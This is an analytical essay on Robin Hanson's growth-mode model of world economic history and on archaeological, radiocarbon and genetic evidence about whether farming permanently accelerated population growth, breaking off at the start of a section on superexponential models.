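A rough calculation shows where the power of 2.4 comes from. The hunting mode barely grows after 10,000 BCE, so it is still at about 4 million people when farming catches up in 4856 BCE. The population figures Hanson used, which go back to McEvedy and Jones, are 5 million in 5000 BCE and 7 million in 4000 BCE. Combining the two modes with a power of 2.4 gives 5.4 million at the crossing, which fits those figures well, while adding them would give 8 million, which is too high.

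The estimate therefore depends on a few round population figures for the millennia around 5000 BCE, which reflect the assumption in the atlas that farming had barely affected the world total before then. If the world held 8 million people at the crossing, the same calculation would give a power of 1, and farming would appear to have grown alongside hunting without competing with it. Farming and hunting did compete for land, but the fit adds little evidence for this.

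### Industry as a complement to farming

The power of 0.094 describes the opposite relationship. Hanson suggests that better farming released workers for industry, and that industry in turn improved farm technology. Because each made the other more productive, growth sped up gradually.

Hanson does not take the labels literally, however, because in the table's CES fit the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020. The programmer Hal Finney questioned such a late date when Hanson announced an earlier version, in which it was 2019. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) pointed out that farmers were a tiny percentage of the American population, and he would have expected the West's industrial output to exceed the whole world's agriculture. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years when stock prices had taken 15 to 20 years to double for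 most of the century.

Hanson (2000) replied the same day that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when growth is half as fast as it will be at the end. A current doubling time of 15 years was therefore consistent with a final one of 6.3 years. Calculations from the model support this reply, since a power of 0.094 implies a doubling time of about 19 years in 1950 and 14 years in 2000.

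Hanson's May version accepts that much of today's non-farm economy must belong to the "old" mode. He looked for the new mode among activities that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years when they were small, and found a candidate in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century, and the number of engineers in the United States has doubled every ten years. The new mode may therefore be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, and the old one the slower spread of seeds and tools from place to place. Hanson thinks the match in dates and rates is only weak evidence for this. Other measures of science grew at different speeds (important discoveries doubled every 20 years), so a match with one of them is not very surprising.

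### How well the models fit

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the CES form. He reports 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, the simplest superexponential curve, which reaches infinity in 2004.

An average error under 2% makes the model seem to fit the data more closely than it can. With a doubling time of 909 years, output grows by 46% in five centuries, but in the population figures behind Hanson's series, population doubles between 1000 and 500 BCE. Unless income per person fell sharply, the model must miss output on at least one of those dates by well over 10%. Hanson minimized errors in the logarithm of output, so the percentages probably measure those errors. For an economy of 100 million subsistence incomes, an error of 1.7% in the logarithm is an error of about 37% in output, and an error of 10% in the logarithm is a factor of six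 in output.

Hanson attributes most of the remaining error to fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years. These fluctuations last about as long as the economy took to double in the farming era, so growth in that era was steady only when averaged over several doublings.

The exponential models also have more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, which has at most three. The sum of exponentials has eight, a size and a growth rate for each of its four terms. The CES form also has eight, with two powers in place of the fourth term, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than the sum's. Some of the hyperbola's larger error comes from having fewer parameters, but that alone would hardly explain a gap between 10% and 2%.

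As a harder test, Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow over the next century. The sum predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual factor of 37 in his series. The CES form predicted 22, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson still prefers the CES form.

The CES form also does worse on the years since 2000. It implies that the doubling time would fall to about 13 years by 2010, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson's series includes De Long's extra allowance for new kinds of goods, and if that allowance continued at its average pace, the comparable figure is about 16 years. That is close to the 15 years given by the four-term sum, which implies no further acceleration. Both tests therefore favour the four-term sum, despite its unexplained 58-year mode,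 over the CES form with its three tidy transitions. The choice makes little difference for farming, since the two models give it nearly the same doubling time and date, but it matters for any claim that farming and industry each brought a similar speed-up. Industry is about 140 times faster than farming only if the world eventually reaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, which it has never sustained. At the observed 15 years, industry is about 60 times faster.

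### What changed from version to version

Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, giving the current mode a doubling time of 15 years. The version of 22 March 2000, announced in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, still used Deevey's guesses at prehistoric populations. Its tables, which Finney copied into his reply, show how much the early part of the model depends on those guesses.

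| Version | Hunting (years to double) | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000, sum | 515,000, then about 136,000 | 860 | 58, then 15 |
| March 2000, CES | 1,367,000, then 130,000 | 908 | 6.3 |
| May 2000, sum | 230,000 | 860 | 58, then 15 |
| May 2000, CES | 224,000 | 909 | 6.3 |

(Finney's copy prints 13,000 in place of 136,000, but the ratios beside it show that a digit is missing.)

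Finney's copy shows that, with Deevey's numbers, the foraging era needed two modes, and the later one overtook the earlier between about 690,000 and 615,000 BCE. By 12 April, Hanson had substituted the newer estimates and added the growth of brains, and the two foraging modes became one. The replacement also increased the apparent effect of farming, from about 140 times faster growth than hunting in the March CES fit to about 250 times faster in the May fit. The farming doubling time moved by only one year, though, because it depends on many data points after 5000 BCE, none of which changed.

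Later authors usually cite the December 2000 version. Its abstract keeps the four-term sum, the CES combination of three modes and the reading of farming as a substitute. It adds that world output rose a few hundredfold under each mode, and that each new mode was about a hundred times as fast as the last. The May abstract gave the future doubling time in weeks and the December one gives it in days. This is mostly a change of unit, since the May estimates of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks equal 9 to 16 days. Hanson is also more careful in December, writing that the history only "weakly suggests" that a faster mode is coming.

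Later restatements round the numbers. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay by Hanson that Finney circulated in 2004, hunters double every 225,000 years, farmers every 900, and industry every 15, with industry's doubling time falling toward about six years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson drops the six-year figure and uses only the 15-year one, so the speed-ups range from 60-fold to 250-fold. This is easier to defend because people have observed that growth rate, but the ratios no longer agree closely. The article nevertheless opens with Hanson expecting a more dramatic break than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this "a bit too boldly" put, since his last draft had said only that a break "may" come and might be just as dramatic.

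A later blog post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, rounds farming's doubling time up to a thousand years and adds two more regularities. The typical social group grew from thirty people among foragers to a thousand among farmers and a million in industrial societies, each figure roughly the square of the last. Each era also has a characteristic cycle that lasts about a quarter to a third of its doubling time. For farming, this is the two or three centuries in which empires rose and fell. Hanson writes that he has no idea why the cycles follow this rule. A match is easy to find with only three eras and many cycles to choose from, and the forager example falls outside the stated range, since its ice-age cycle of 100,000 years is 40% of the 250,000-year doubling time.

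### Why faster modes did not come sooner

Taken literally, Hanson's model gives an odd explanation for why the world spent two million years growing 250 times more slowly than the farming rate. Exponential terms have no beginning, so, as Roodman observes, the processes behind every later revolution must already have been at work in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. These processes started from different sizes and took different lengths of time to become large enough to notice.

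This cannot be literally true of farming. In the May CES fit, the farming term stood at about 4 million people in 4856 BCE and doubled every 909 years. If it had always grown at that rate, it would have been equivalent to one person around 25,000 BCE, and to a fraction of a person with some 650 zeros after the decimal point in 2 million BCE. The curve is meaningful only after farming began. At 10,000 BCE, about when people first domesticated plants and animals, it implies the equivalent of 80,000 people living by farming, so the real sector would have needed either a large start or faster early growth to match the curve.

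Hanson's own explanation is that a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In the 2004 essay, he suggests that farming may have had to wait until the population of hunters was dense enough, and industry until there were enough farmers. On a graph of growth rate against economic size, each mode is then a flat step, and the economy has to reach the end of one step before it can climb to the next.

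Hanson also offers a version that involves chance. Larger economies make more attempts to find a new way to grow, so a discovery becomes likely at roughly a certain scale, though luck can bring it forward or delay it. Kremer and Roodman use the same idea, that larger populations innovate faster, to explain continuous acceleration. But in their models extra innovation raises the growth rate a little at a time, while in Hanson's it accumulates without effect until somebody finds the next mode. Roodman points out that if such modes kept following one another, each faster than the last, the whole sequence would be superexponential and end in a singularity.

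In Hanson's model, the growth rate within a mode holds steady while the economy grows a few hundredfold. His IEEE Spectrum article attributes this to two tendencies that offset each other. People use up the easiest ideas first, which slows growth, while a larger economy tries out more ideas, which speeds it up. *The Growth Groove Game*, another of his later posts, repeats that the two were "roughly balanced" in every mode. Neither text explains why they balance so closely, or why the balance broke only two or three times in two million years. Hanson acknowledges that economists still know fairly little about what caused the past transitions.

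### Was the switch to farming sharp or smooth?

The transition to farming is "sharp" and the transition to industry "gradual" only relative to the modes' doubling times, since the transition to farming took longer in years. In the May CES fit, the weight on the farming mode rises from 10% to 90% between about 6050 and 3650 BCE, which takes 2,400 years. The weight on the industrial mode rises by the same amount between about 1806 and 2234, or 430 years. These lengths agree with Hanson's 2008 article, which gives a few millennia for the first switch and a few centuries for the second. The switch to farming lasted less than three farming doubling times, while the switch to industry lasts nearly seventy industrial ones. The switch to farming also took about 1% of a hunting doubling time, while the switch to industry takes almost half of a farming one.

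In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson instead proposes that the transitions to farming and industry were similarly smooth. If so, he writes, growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, just as it accelerated from 1600 to 1900.

The post and the paper disagree. In the CES fit, world growth in 10,000 BCE is only about 2% above the hunting rate. There is no long acceleration before farming, and most of the change comes between 6000 and 3000 BCE. The 2004 essay and the 2008 article agree with the paper in describing the transition to farming as the more abrupt one.

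The two accounts differ only in farming's CES power. If it were 0.094, the same as industry's, instead of 2.4, farming's weight would take about 62,000 years to rise from 10% to 90%, much as the post describes. But that version fits Hanson's own data very badly. For growth to be near full speed 5,000 years ago after such a slow transition, it must already have been fast in 10,000 BCE, and world output would have grown more than twentyfold by 5000 BCE. In the population series he used, population grows by a quarter over the same period.

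Hanson could reply that the post is about growth in "capacity", which disasters could keep people from using for a time, so gains in foragers' abilities might not have increased their numbers right away. That would save the prediction, but the model would then describe capacity instead of the output series, and the doubling times in the paper would not apply to it.

As evidence for the smooth account, the post quotes a news report in *Science* on stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and on a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. Both finds count against a sudden revolution in human behaviour, but neither is a measure of growth. Early forerunners of village life are also consistent with the sharp account, in which a small new sector can exist for thousands of years before it affects the world total. To tell the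 accounts apart, researchers would need to know whether populations were already growing faster in the tens of thousands of years before farming began.

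## What archaeology and genetics show about growth before and after farming

Researchers can estimate how fast ancient populations grew without using the world population series. They count archaeological remains, study the ages at death of people buried in cemeteries, and infer past growth from the genes of living people. These methods can show whether a particular population grew faster after it took up farming, and whether forager populations elsewhere were growing at the same time, but they do not give the size of the world's population.

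### How radiocarbon dates become a growth rate

A summed radiocarbon record is the number of dated archaeological samples from each period. Researchers use it to estimate relative population size, because more people light more fires and eat more animals, and so leave more charcoal and bone. If twice as many samples from a region date to 5000 BCE as to 6000 BCE, the region's population may have doubled in between.

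Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. After they die, it decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate a sample's age from how much is left. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied over time, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert each measurement into a range of possible calendar dates, some more probable than others. Adding up these ranges for thousands of samples gives a curve that is higher for periods with more samples.

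Older material has had longer to rot or wash away, so even a population of constant size leaves a curve that rises toward the present. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, corrected for this with a formula from earlier research. The amount of material that survives from *t* years ago is proportional to

(t + 2,176)^(−1.39)

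By this formula, 2.4 times as much survives from 6,000 years ago as from 13,000 years ago. Over those 7,000 years, the difference would make a constant population appear to grow by 0.012% a year. Zahid and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the curve at each date by the formula's value. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the result. The slope of that line is the growth rate.

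Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, left the correction out of their main analysis of western Argentina. They argued that the formula is very uncertain for the last 6,000 years, that it amplifies noise, and that it ignores the fact that large settlements tend to preserve more material than small ones. In their case, the correction made no difference to the long-term pattern.

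Archaeologists also choose what to date. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, found many dates from South Asia between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after. They suspected that this pattern reflected researchers' interests rather than an absence of people. A famous site can supply far more dates than its population would justify. Many researchers therefore group the dates from each site into phases and count each phase once, although Zahid and colleagues gave every date equal weight.

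The calibration curve can produce false spikes too. To find out which fluctuations were real, Zahid and colleagues simulated 1,000 records of a population that grew at a constant rate. The actual record varied more than the simulated ones, so they concluded that some of its fluctuations were real.

### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid and colleagues used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging throughout the study period. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by 0.041% a year (±0.003 percentage points). At that rate it doubled about every 1,700 years and grew roughly eighteenfold over the whole period. Without the correction for lost material, the rate was 0.053%.

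Growth was uneven. The population was within a factor of 1.25 of its trend about half the time and within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time. Over a single century, it could rise or fall at more than ten times the long-run rate.

Zahid and colleagues compared their result with published rates for Australia, for North America as a whole and for Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming. All the rates were close to 0.04% a year. The researchers concluded that the introduction of farming could not be directly linked to faster long-run growth.

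This is a serious problem for the claim that farming caused a huge jump in growth. In Hanson's model, foragers double every 224,000 years and farmers every 909 years, a roughly 250-fold difference in growth rate. If the Wyoming and Colorado foragers were typical, farmers grew less than twice as fast as foragers who lived a few thousand years earlier. Most of the 250-fold difference would then come from comparing the last several thousand years with the two million years before them.

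The result also conflicts with the world population figures. In Kremer's table, population grows by only 0.009% a year, from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 7 million in 4000 BCE. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew more than four times as fast over nearly the same period. Either these foragers were unusual, or the table understates growth in the first millennia after the ice age. The table could easily be wrong, since McEvedy and Jones assumed that foragers always lived at about the same density.

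As a check, Zahid and colleagues used the HYDE database to calculate a world growth rate of 0.043% for the period from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago. They regarded this as independent support because HYDE does not use radiocarbon dates. But HYDE's early figures are mostly educated guesses, so the agreement adds little evidence.

The comparison between foragers and farmers is imperfect because the European growth rate is an average over both. Researchers estimated it by fitting a single curve to dates between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago, but farming reached central Europe about 7,500 years ago and Britain only about 6,000 years ago. The average could therefore hide an increase in the growth rate partway through.

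Another weakness is that a date counts the same whether it comes from a hunters' camp or a larger farming village. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, used descriptions of 20 foraging and 72 farming societies to compare community sizes. When they paired communities at random, the median farming community had 3.7 times as many people as the foraging one. After also comparing the areas of ancient settlements, they assumed each farming site represented two to eight times as many people as a foraging site.

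Counting dates alone would not reveal an increase of that size. Spread over the 6,000 years of the European curve, it would add between 0.012% and 0.035% a year, raising the European rate from 0.04% to between 0.05% and 0.08%. Farming populations could therefore have grown up to twice as fast as the Wyoming and Colorado foragers without Zahid and colleagues detecting the difference.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the period chosen. The population of Wyoming and Colorado stopped growing about 6,000 years ago and later declined until about 3,000 years ago. Zahid and colleagues left these years out because a record for the whole continent showed no such decline, and they suggested that people might have moved away. Including those 3,000 years would lower average growth since 13,000 years ago from 0.041% to 0.029% a year, even if the population had stayed level instead of declining.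 People had also reached the Americas only a few thousand years before the record begins, so early growth may partly reflect the settlement of new land.

These objections make it doubtful that forager and farmer populations grew at exactly the same rate, but they do not support the claim that the rates differed a hundredfold or more in the same climate.

### Farming or the end of the ice age?

Growth of 0.04% a year cannot have continued for very long. Zahid and colleagues calculated backwards at that rate from a world population of about 1 billion in 1800 and arrived at a few individuals around 50,000 years ago. They thought this was roughly compatible with a small African population at that time, followed by growth and a decline in the coldest part of the ice age. But our species is at least 200,000 years old, so average growth must have been much slower before 50,000 years ago.

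The same calculation gives about 9 million people in 10,000 BCE, more than twice the usual estimate of 4 million but close to the 10 million that some authors prefer. The growth rate must still have risen at some point, because a population that had been growing at 0.04% for hundreds of thousands of years would have been far larger. But if forager populations in North America and Australia also grew faster, farming cannot fully explain the increase.

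The climate changed at about the time farming began. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, describe an ice-age climate that swung widely over centuries and millennia. These swings became much smaller after about 11,700 years ago, at the start of the present warm period, the Holocene. The world also became warmer and wetter, and the air contained more carbon dioxide, which helps plants grow. Farming and other ways of living mainly on plants became practical, and Richerson and colleagues think both farmers and foragers gradually ate more plants. In their view, the special potential of farming is hard to detect until the middle of the Holocene, several thousand years after people first domesticated crops.

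On this explanation, the climate raised growth everywhere, and farming was one of several results. This explains the similar growth among foragers and farmers better than farming alone does. But it does not fit all the evidence, because Richerson and colleagues themselves date the start of a steady rise in human numbers to about 50,000 years ago, when the climate was especially unstable. Zahid and colleagues do not settle on climate as the cause, and leave open the possibility that something in human biology kept long-run growth at a similar rate everywhere.

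The radiocarbon evidence cannot settle the matter, because the Wyoming and Colorado record that Zahid and colleagues analysed starts only 13,000 years ago and covers very little of the ice age. A record like this also could not confirm Hanson's figure for foragers. A population that doubles every 224,000 years grows by about 2% in 7,000 years, and a small mistake in the correction for lost material would hide that growth.

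If a change in climate caused most of the acceleration, then one of the few past accelerations began with an event outside the economy. Forecasters could then learn little from it about whether an economy speeds up by itself once it becomes large enough or discovers a new technology.

### More births, then more deaths

The case for faster population growth under farming began when the French demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel noticed that cemeteries from soon after farming arrived contain an unusually high share of young people. When women have more children, each generation is larger than the last, so the young make up more of the population and more of the dead. A high share of young skeletons is therefore a sign of high fertility, though it can be mistaken for a sign of poor health.

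Bocquet-Appel called the change the Neolithic demographic transition. Fertility rose as people settled down and ate more starchy food, perhaps because mothers had more energy to spare and could conceive again sooner after a birth. Mortality later rose too, and growth slowed.

Downey and colleagues repeated the test with 101 European cemeteries, including ones from Bocquet-Appel's collection. They measured the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 among those aged 5 or over, leaving out younger children because their remains are often missing. Because farming reached different places at different times, they dated each cemetery relative to when farming arrived in its area. The median share rose from 16% before farming to 27% afterwards, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The share climbed for about 720 years and then levelled off. The cemeteries from before farming showed no sign of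 long-term growth.

Zahid and colleagues accept that fertility may have risen, but explain that this need not have raised long-run growth. Using death rates from modern foragers, they calculated that women needed an average of 4.11 births each for the population to grow by 0.04% a year, and 4.15 for it to grow by 0.08%. Small differences between births and deaths therefore have large effects over thousands of years.

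By one estimate, women had two more births each after the transition to farming. With no change in mortality, that would raise population growth to roughly 1.6% a year, doubling the population every 45 years or so. At that rate, a village of 100 people would have hundreds of millions of descendants after a thousand years. Deaths must therefore have caught up with births within a few centuries. Cemetery evidence shows that fertility rose, but not how fast the population grew, because it does not measure mortality separately.

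Downey and colleagues estimated population growth from 8,023 radiocarbon dates, which they collected from 24 regions of central and northwestern Europe and grouped into 4,090 phases of occupation. After farming arrived, the population grew by an average of 0.172% a year for 420 years, which roughly doubled it. It then shrank by 0.024% a year for 840 years, a total decline of about a fifth.

Across both phases, growth averaged about 0.04% a year over 1,260 years, the same rate Zahid and colleagues found among foragers. The close match is partly luck, because the two teams treated lost material and the size of settlements differently. But it shows how both results could be right, since farmers could grow in number four times as fast as the Wyoming foragers for four centuries and still average the same rate over a longer period.

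In Europe, though, the population seems to have grown faster after farming than before it. The number of dates from foraging sites rose by about 0.012% a year before farming arrived. Downey and colleagues did not correct for lost material, which could account for nearly all of that rise, so radiocarbon dates and cemeteries both suggest that Europe's forager population was barely growing. This is some of the best evidence that farming raised growth over more than a thousand years. But a single boom and bust cannot show whether the change lasted, because it includes the one-time increase from replacing foragers with farmers.

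#### How common were the busts?

An earlier analysis by several of the same archaeologists found this pattern in 10 of 12 regions of western Europe, where the number of dates rose significantly when farming arrived and then dropped. Some of the declines were comparable to the Black Death, which killed an estimated 30% to 60% of people. The declines showed little connection with records of past climate, so the archaeologists suspected causes within the societies, such as exhausted soil or dependence on too few crops.

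*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) describes further population booms and busts lasting into the Bronze Age, while the overall trend rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) finds that the population of the central Mediterranean increased markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years later.

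Researchers still disagree about the causes and size of the declines. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) reports a link with climate that the earlier analysis did not find. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019) reports no steep fall after the first increase in central Europe and southern Scandinavia. It finds a major increase in the late fourth and early third millennia BCE, which it connects with wagons and better ploughing.

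Pollen suggests the opposite for that period. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) reports that forests grew back in southern Sweden and eastern Denmark at various times between about 3100 and 2800 BCE, and in the Paris Basin between 2900 and 2500 BCE. Trees usually return when people abandon fields and pastures. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on what archaeologists choose to date. It supports a severe population decline, but not necessarily the one that followed the arrival of farming, since people in the Paris Basin had already been farming for about two thousand years.

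### Why genetic studies give earlier dates

Genes also preserve a rough record of population size. The larger a population is, the further back two people's most recent common ancestor usually lived. Geneticists can therefore compare the DNA of living people to estimate when their ancestors' numbers grew.

In 2011 Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain used mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, to look for population growth during the Holocene in Europe, Africa and Southeast Asia. John Hawks, whose estimate of early human numbers Hanson used, discussed their work in a blog post, *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions* (2011). He thought their work supported two phases of growth in Africa, one before 30,000 years ago and the other with the spread of farming.

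Later studies have had trouble finding the second phase. Aimé, Laval and colleagues (2013), in *Human Genetic Data Reveal Contrasting Demographic Patterns between Sedentary and Nomadic Populations*, examined 66 populations in Africa and Eurasia. In Africa, the ancestors of today's farmers had multiplied, but those of today's hunter-gatherers had not. This growth appears to have come long before farming. Mitochondrial DNA dated the growth of farming populations in central Africa to at least 31,000 years ago, but farming began there only 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. The ancestors of the Han Chinese began to multiply at least 36,000 years ago, about 27,000 years before farming in East Asia.

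These dates are imprecise because they depend on estimates of how fast DNA mutates. Aimé and colleagues used two mutation rates for each kind of DNA, and the slower one roughly doubled every date. Even with the faster rate, most of the growth came long before farming. They suggested that growth might have led to farming, with populations that were already growing more likely to take it up.

A different analysis, which Zahid and colleagues cite, used more than 900 mitochondrial genomes and dated major expansions to between 15,000 and 11,000 years ago in Africa and from about 13,000 years ago in Europe. These dates are near the end of the ice age and before farming in both places, so they fit the climate explanation fairly well. But they are tens of thousands of years later than many of Aimé and colleagues' dates, so the genetic evidence does not support a single alternative.

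In *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) analysed mitochondrial genomes from over 1,700 people in 20 populations and found no change in population size that matched the arrival of farming. Most of the changes they found were much older, and some could reflect populations dividing or mixing instead of growing. Yet they accept the archaeological evidence that farming greatly increased the number of people. This is a reason for caution about all these results, because a method that fails to detect an increase found by archaeologists cannot rule out a change in the growth rate.

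### A larger population is not a faster growth rate

Arguments about farming often combine three different claims: that it raised the number of people a region could support, that it made populations grow faster for a few centuries, and that it permanently raised the long-run growth rate. A forecast based on growth modes depends on the third claim.

The model that Freeman and colleagues use makes the difference clear. In its simplest form, the growth rate per person is

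r − S × p / K

Here *r* is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, *p* is its density, *K* is the productivity of its resources and *S* is the burden of living together in a society. Growth slows as density rises and stops when *p* reaches its ceiling, *rK/S*.

Suppose a population is at its ceiling, *K*, and could grow by 2% a year if resources were unlimited. A new crop then doubles *K*. Annual growth rises from zero to 1%, then slows as the population approaches the new ceiling. After about 230 years, the population is within 1% of that ceiling and has almost stopped growing, so the crop has permanently doubled the population but only temporarily raised its growth rate.

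Long-run population growth depends on how often people raise the maximum population the land can support, and by how much. If they double that maximum once every 1,700 years, the population grows by an average of 0.04% a year, however quickly it reaches each new limit. For farming to raise the long-run growth rate, farmers had to keep raising the limit faster than foragers did. Improvements such as the plough and irrigation might have let them do so, but a population boom after the first crops arrive is not evidence that they did.

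#### What happened in Argentina

Freeman and colleagues looked for this pattern in three neighbouring dry areas of western Argentina. People in the northern and central areas took up maize, while those in the southern area continued to forage. The researchers used the earliest part of each area's radiocarbon record to estimate how population density varied with rainfall, then predicted what later density would have been if rainfall had been the only influence.

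During the first period of growth, density was 560% above the prediction in the northern area and 566% above it in the central area. In the southern area, where foragers began to use more wild plants, density was 95% above the prediction. In the second period, density was 36% and 30% above a new prediction in the two maize-growing areas, but 135% above it in the foraging area.

Maize therefore seems to have brought a much larger first increase than new ways of foraging did, but it did not give farmers a lasting advantage in growth, since the foragers gained more the second time. In the central area, density rose when people adopted maize and then fluctuated around the same level for about a thousand years. In the northern area, growth began about 2,950 years ago and continued for 990 years. People there also built more substantial houses and storage pits, and Freeman and colleagues suspect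 that these changes in how people lived together helped sustain growth.

The percentages are less certain than they look, because the researchers attributed almost everything that rainfall did not explain to new ways of getting food, and they had only about 750 years of early data for the northern area. But the contrast between the large initial gain and the pause that followed does not depend on the exact numbers.

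#### How farmers replaced foragers

Farming populations grew quickly when they entered new land. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled the arrival of farming in Denmark, eastern Spain and the Japanese island of Kyushu. In their model, foragers and farmers each grow toward their own maximum population size and lose people when they compete, and foragers can become farmers but farmers cannot become foragers. The researchers ran the model with many combinations of growth, death and migration rates and kept those that best matched the radiocarbon record.

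In all three places, there was at first about one farmer for every seven foragers. The table shows the model's average times, in years, for what followed.

| Place | Radiocarbon dates | Until farmers outnumbered foragers | Until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Spain | 69 | 175 | 341 |
| Kyushu | 58 | 417 | 523 |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 | 735 |

In more than half of the Danish runs, some foragers were still there when the model ended.

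The median growth rate for forager populations was below 1% a year in every case. The farming population on Kyushu grew by about 2% a year, and those in Denmark and Spain grew faster still. Those rates include immigration, which Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues think was important in both European cases.

The 2% a year is how fast farmers could multiply while land was plentiful, like *r* in Freeman's model, so comparing it with the long-run rate of 0.04% doesn't show that farming made growth 50 times faster. The foragers in the model also have a potential growth rate many times higher than 0.04%, but they begin at their ceiling and so cannot grow. The total population also grew more slowly than the number of farmers, because farmers were replacing foragers.

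The model is also weak evidence that farmers multiplied faster than foragers. Before fitting it, the researchers restricted growth to 0.1% to 2.2% a year for foragers and 1.5% to 3.5%, plus migration, for farmers. The estimated rate was therefore very likely to be higher for farmers whatever the data showed. The samples are also small, so many different combinations of rates fit almost equally well.

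Of the three claims, the one that farming raised the ceiling has the strongest evidence. Farming settlements were larger, and in Argentina density stayed well above what rainfall would predict. There is also good evidence that growth sped up for some centuries in many places, although forager populations sometimes surged too. It is unclear whether farming raised the long-run growth rate. The European data suggest that it did, but the comparison with North American foragers suggests that any increase was modest. None of the regional evidence comes close to showing that farming caused a 250-fold increase.

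### How regional surges become slow world growth

Populations grew in bursts, but the world series does not show them because they happened at different times in different places. Lima and colleagues used radiocarbon records from eight regions to estimate when each had its main shift to a larger population. The last column of the table below adds an imaginary example in which each region starts with one million people. Each region's population quadruples within 400 years at the date of its shift and stays the same at all other times.

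| Region | Growth began (years ago) | Main shift (years ago) | World total in the example (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 | 11 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 | 14 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 | 17 |
| South America | about 7,000 | 4,500 | 20 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 | 23 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 | 26 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 | 29 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 | 32 |

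During its surge, each imaginary region grows by 0.35% a year and doubles every 200 years. The world total takes more than 8,000 years to rise from 8 million to 32 million, an average of only 0.017% a year. That rate is fairly steady, at about 0.016% until 5,700 years ago and 0.019% afterwards. No region ever grew at that rate, but someone who saw only the world total might conclude that the population was growing slowly and exponentially everywhere.

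Lima and colleagues looked for one main shift in each region, but they also found between five and ten shorter waves of growth in each. The waves lasted 365 years on average, and most lasted between 250 and 450. They occurred among foragers as well as farmers, including in Australia, where farming played no part in the main shift.

Within most waves, growth first sped up as the population became larger and then slowed down. Lima and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the growth rate is

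R − c × x − w / x

where *x* is the population, *R* is the highest possible growth rate, *c* measures competition for resources and *w* measures how much people need one another's help. A very small group suffers from a lack of help and a very large one from competition, so growth is fastest in between, when *x* equals the square root of *w/c*. They see the same pattern in Europe's growth after the Industrial Revolution, and they argue that neither farming nor industry was unique.

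The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Lima and colleagues applied the formula only to unbroken periods of growth, after smoothing the records over 200 years. A smooth curve that starts level and flattens out at a higher level has to rise slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Many other causes would produce the same shape. Even if growth speeds up within a wave of a few centuries, it may not speed up from one millennium to the next.

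Hanson's model of the world series puts the transition to the farming era at about 4900 BCE, but the main surge in growth came more than three thousand years earlier in the Middle East and more than two thousand years later in South America. The model's date depends on when enough regions had grown to change the world total. The rise around that date was gradual partly because farming took a long time to spread, so its length is a poor guide to how quickly growth changed in any one place.

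## Models that treat farming as part of one accelerating curve

In Kremer's and Roodman's models, a larger population produces more ideas and therefore grows faster. So if farming mainly let more people live on the same land, that alone would permanently speed up growth, which it would not do in Hanson's scheme of growth modes. Farming therefore doesn't require a separate growth mode in these models. It is one of many inventions that each increased the population somewhat and so sped up growth somewhat.

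### The superexponential equation

These models share one equation. If *y* is the size of the population or the economy, then

growth rate of y = s × y^B

The constant *s* sets the overall speed, and *B* is the scale effect, which is zero for exponential growth and above zero for accelerating growth. If *B* is 0.55, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by 46%.

The amount added each year is the growth rate times *y*, or s × y^(1+B). With a little calculus, this means that the quantity 1/y^B falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. Starting from a size of y₀, after *t* years

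1/y^B = 1/y₀^B − s × B × t

A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year must reach zero on a definite date. When 1/y^B reaches zero, *y* is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the waiting time:

years until the singularity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Output in an economy that grows by 1% a year with a *B* of 0.5 would therefore become infinite in 200 years. A smaller positive *B* delays that date but doesn't eliminate it, because each doubling still takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

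| B | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time to infinity, in multiples of the first doubling |
|---|---|---|
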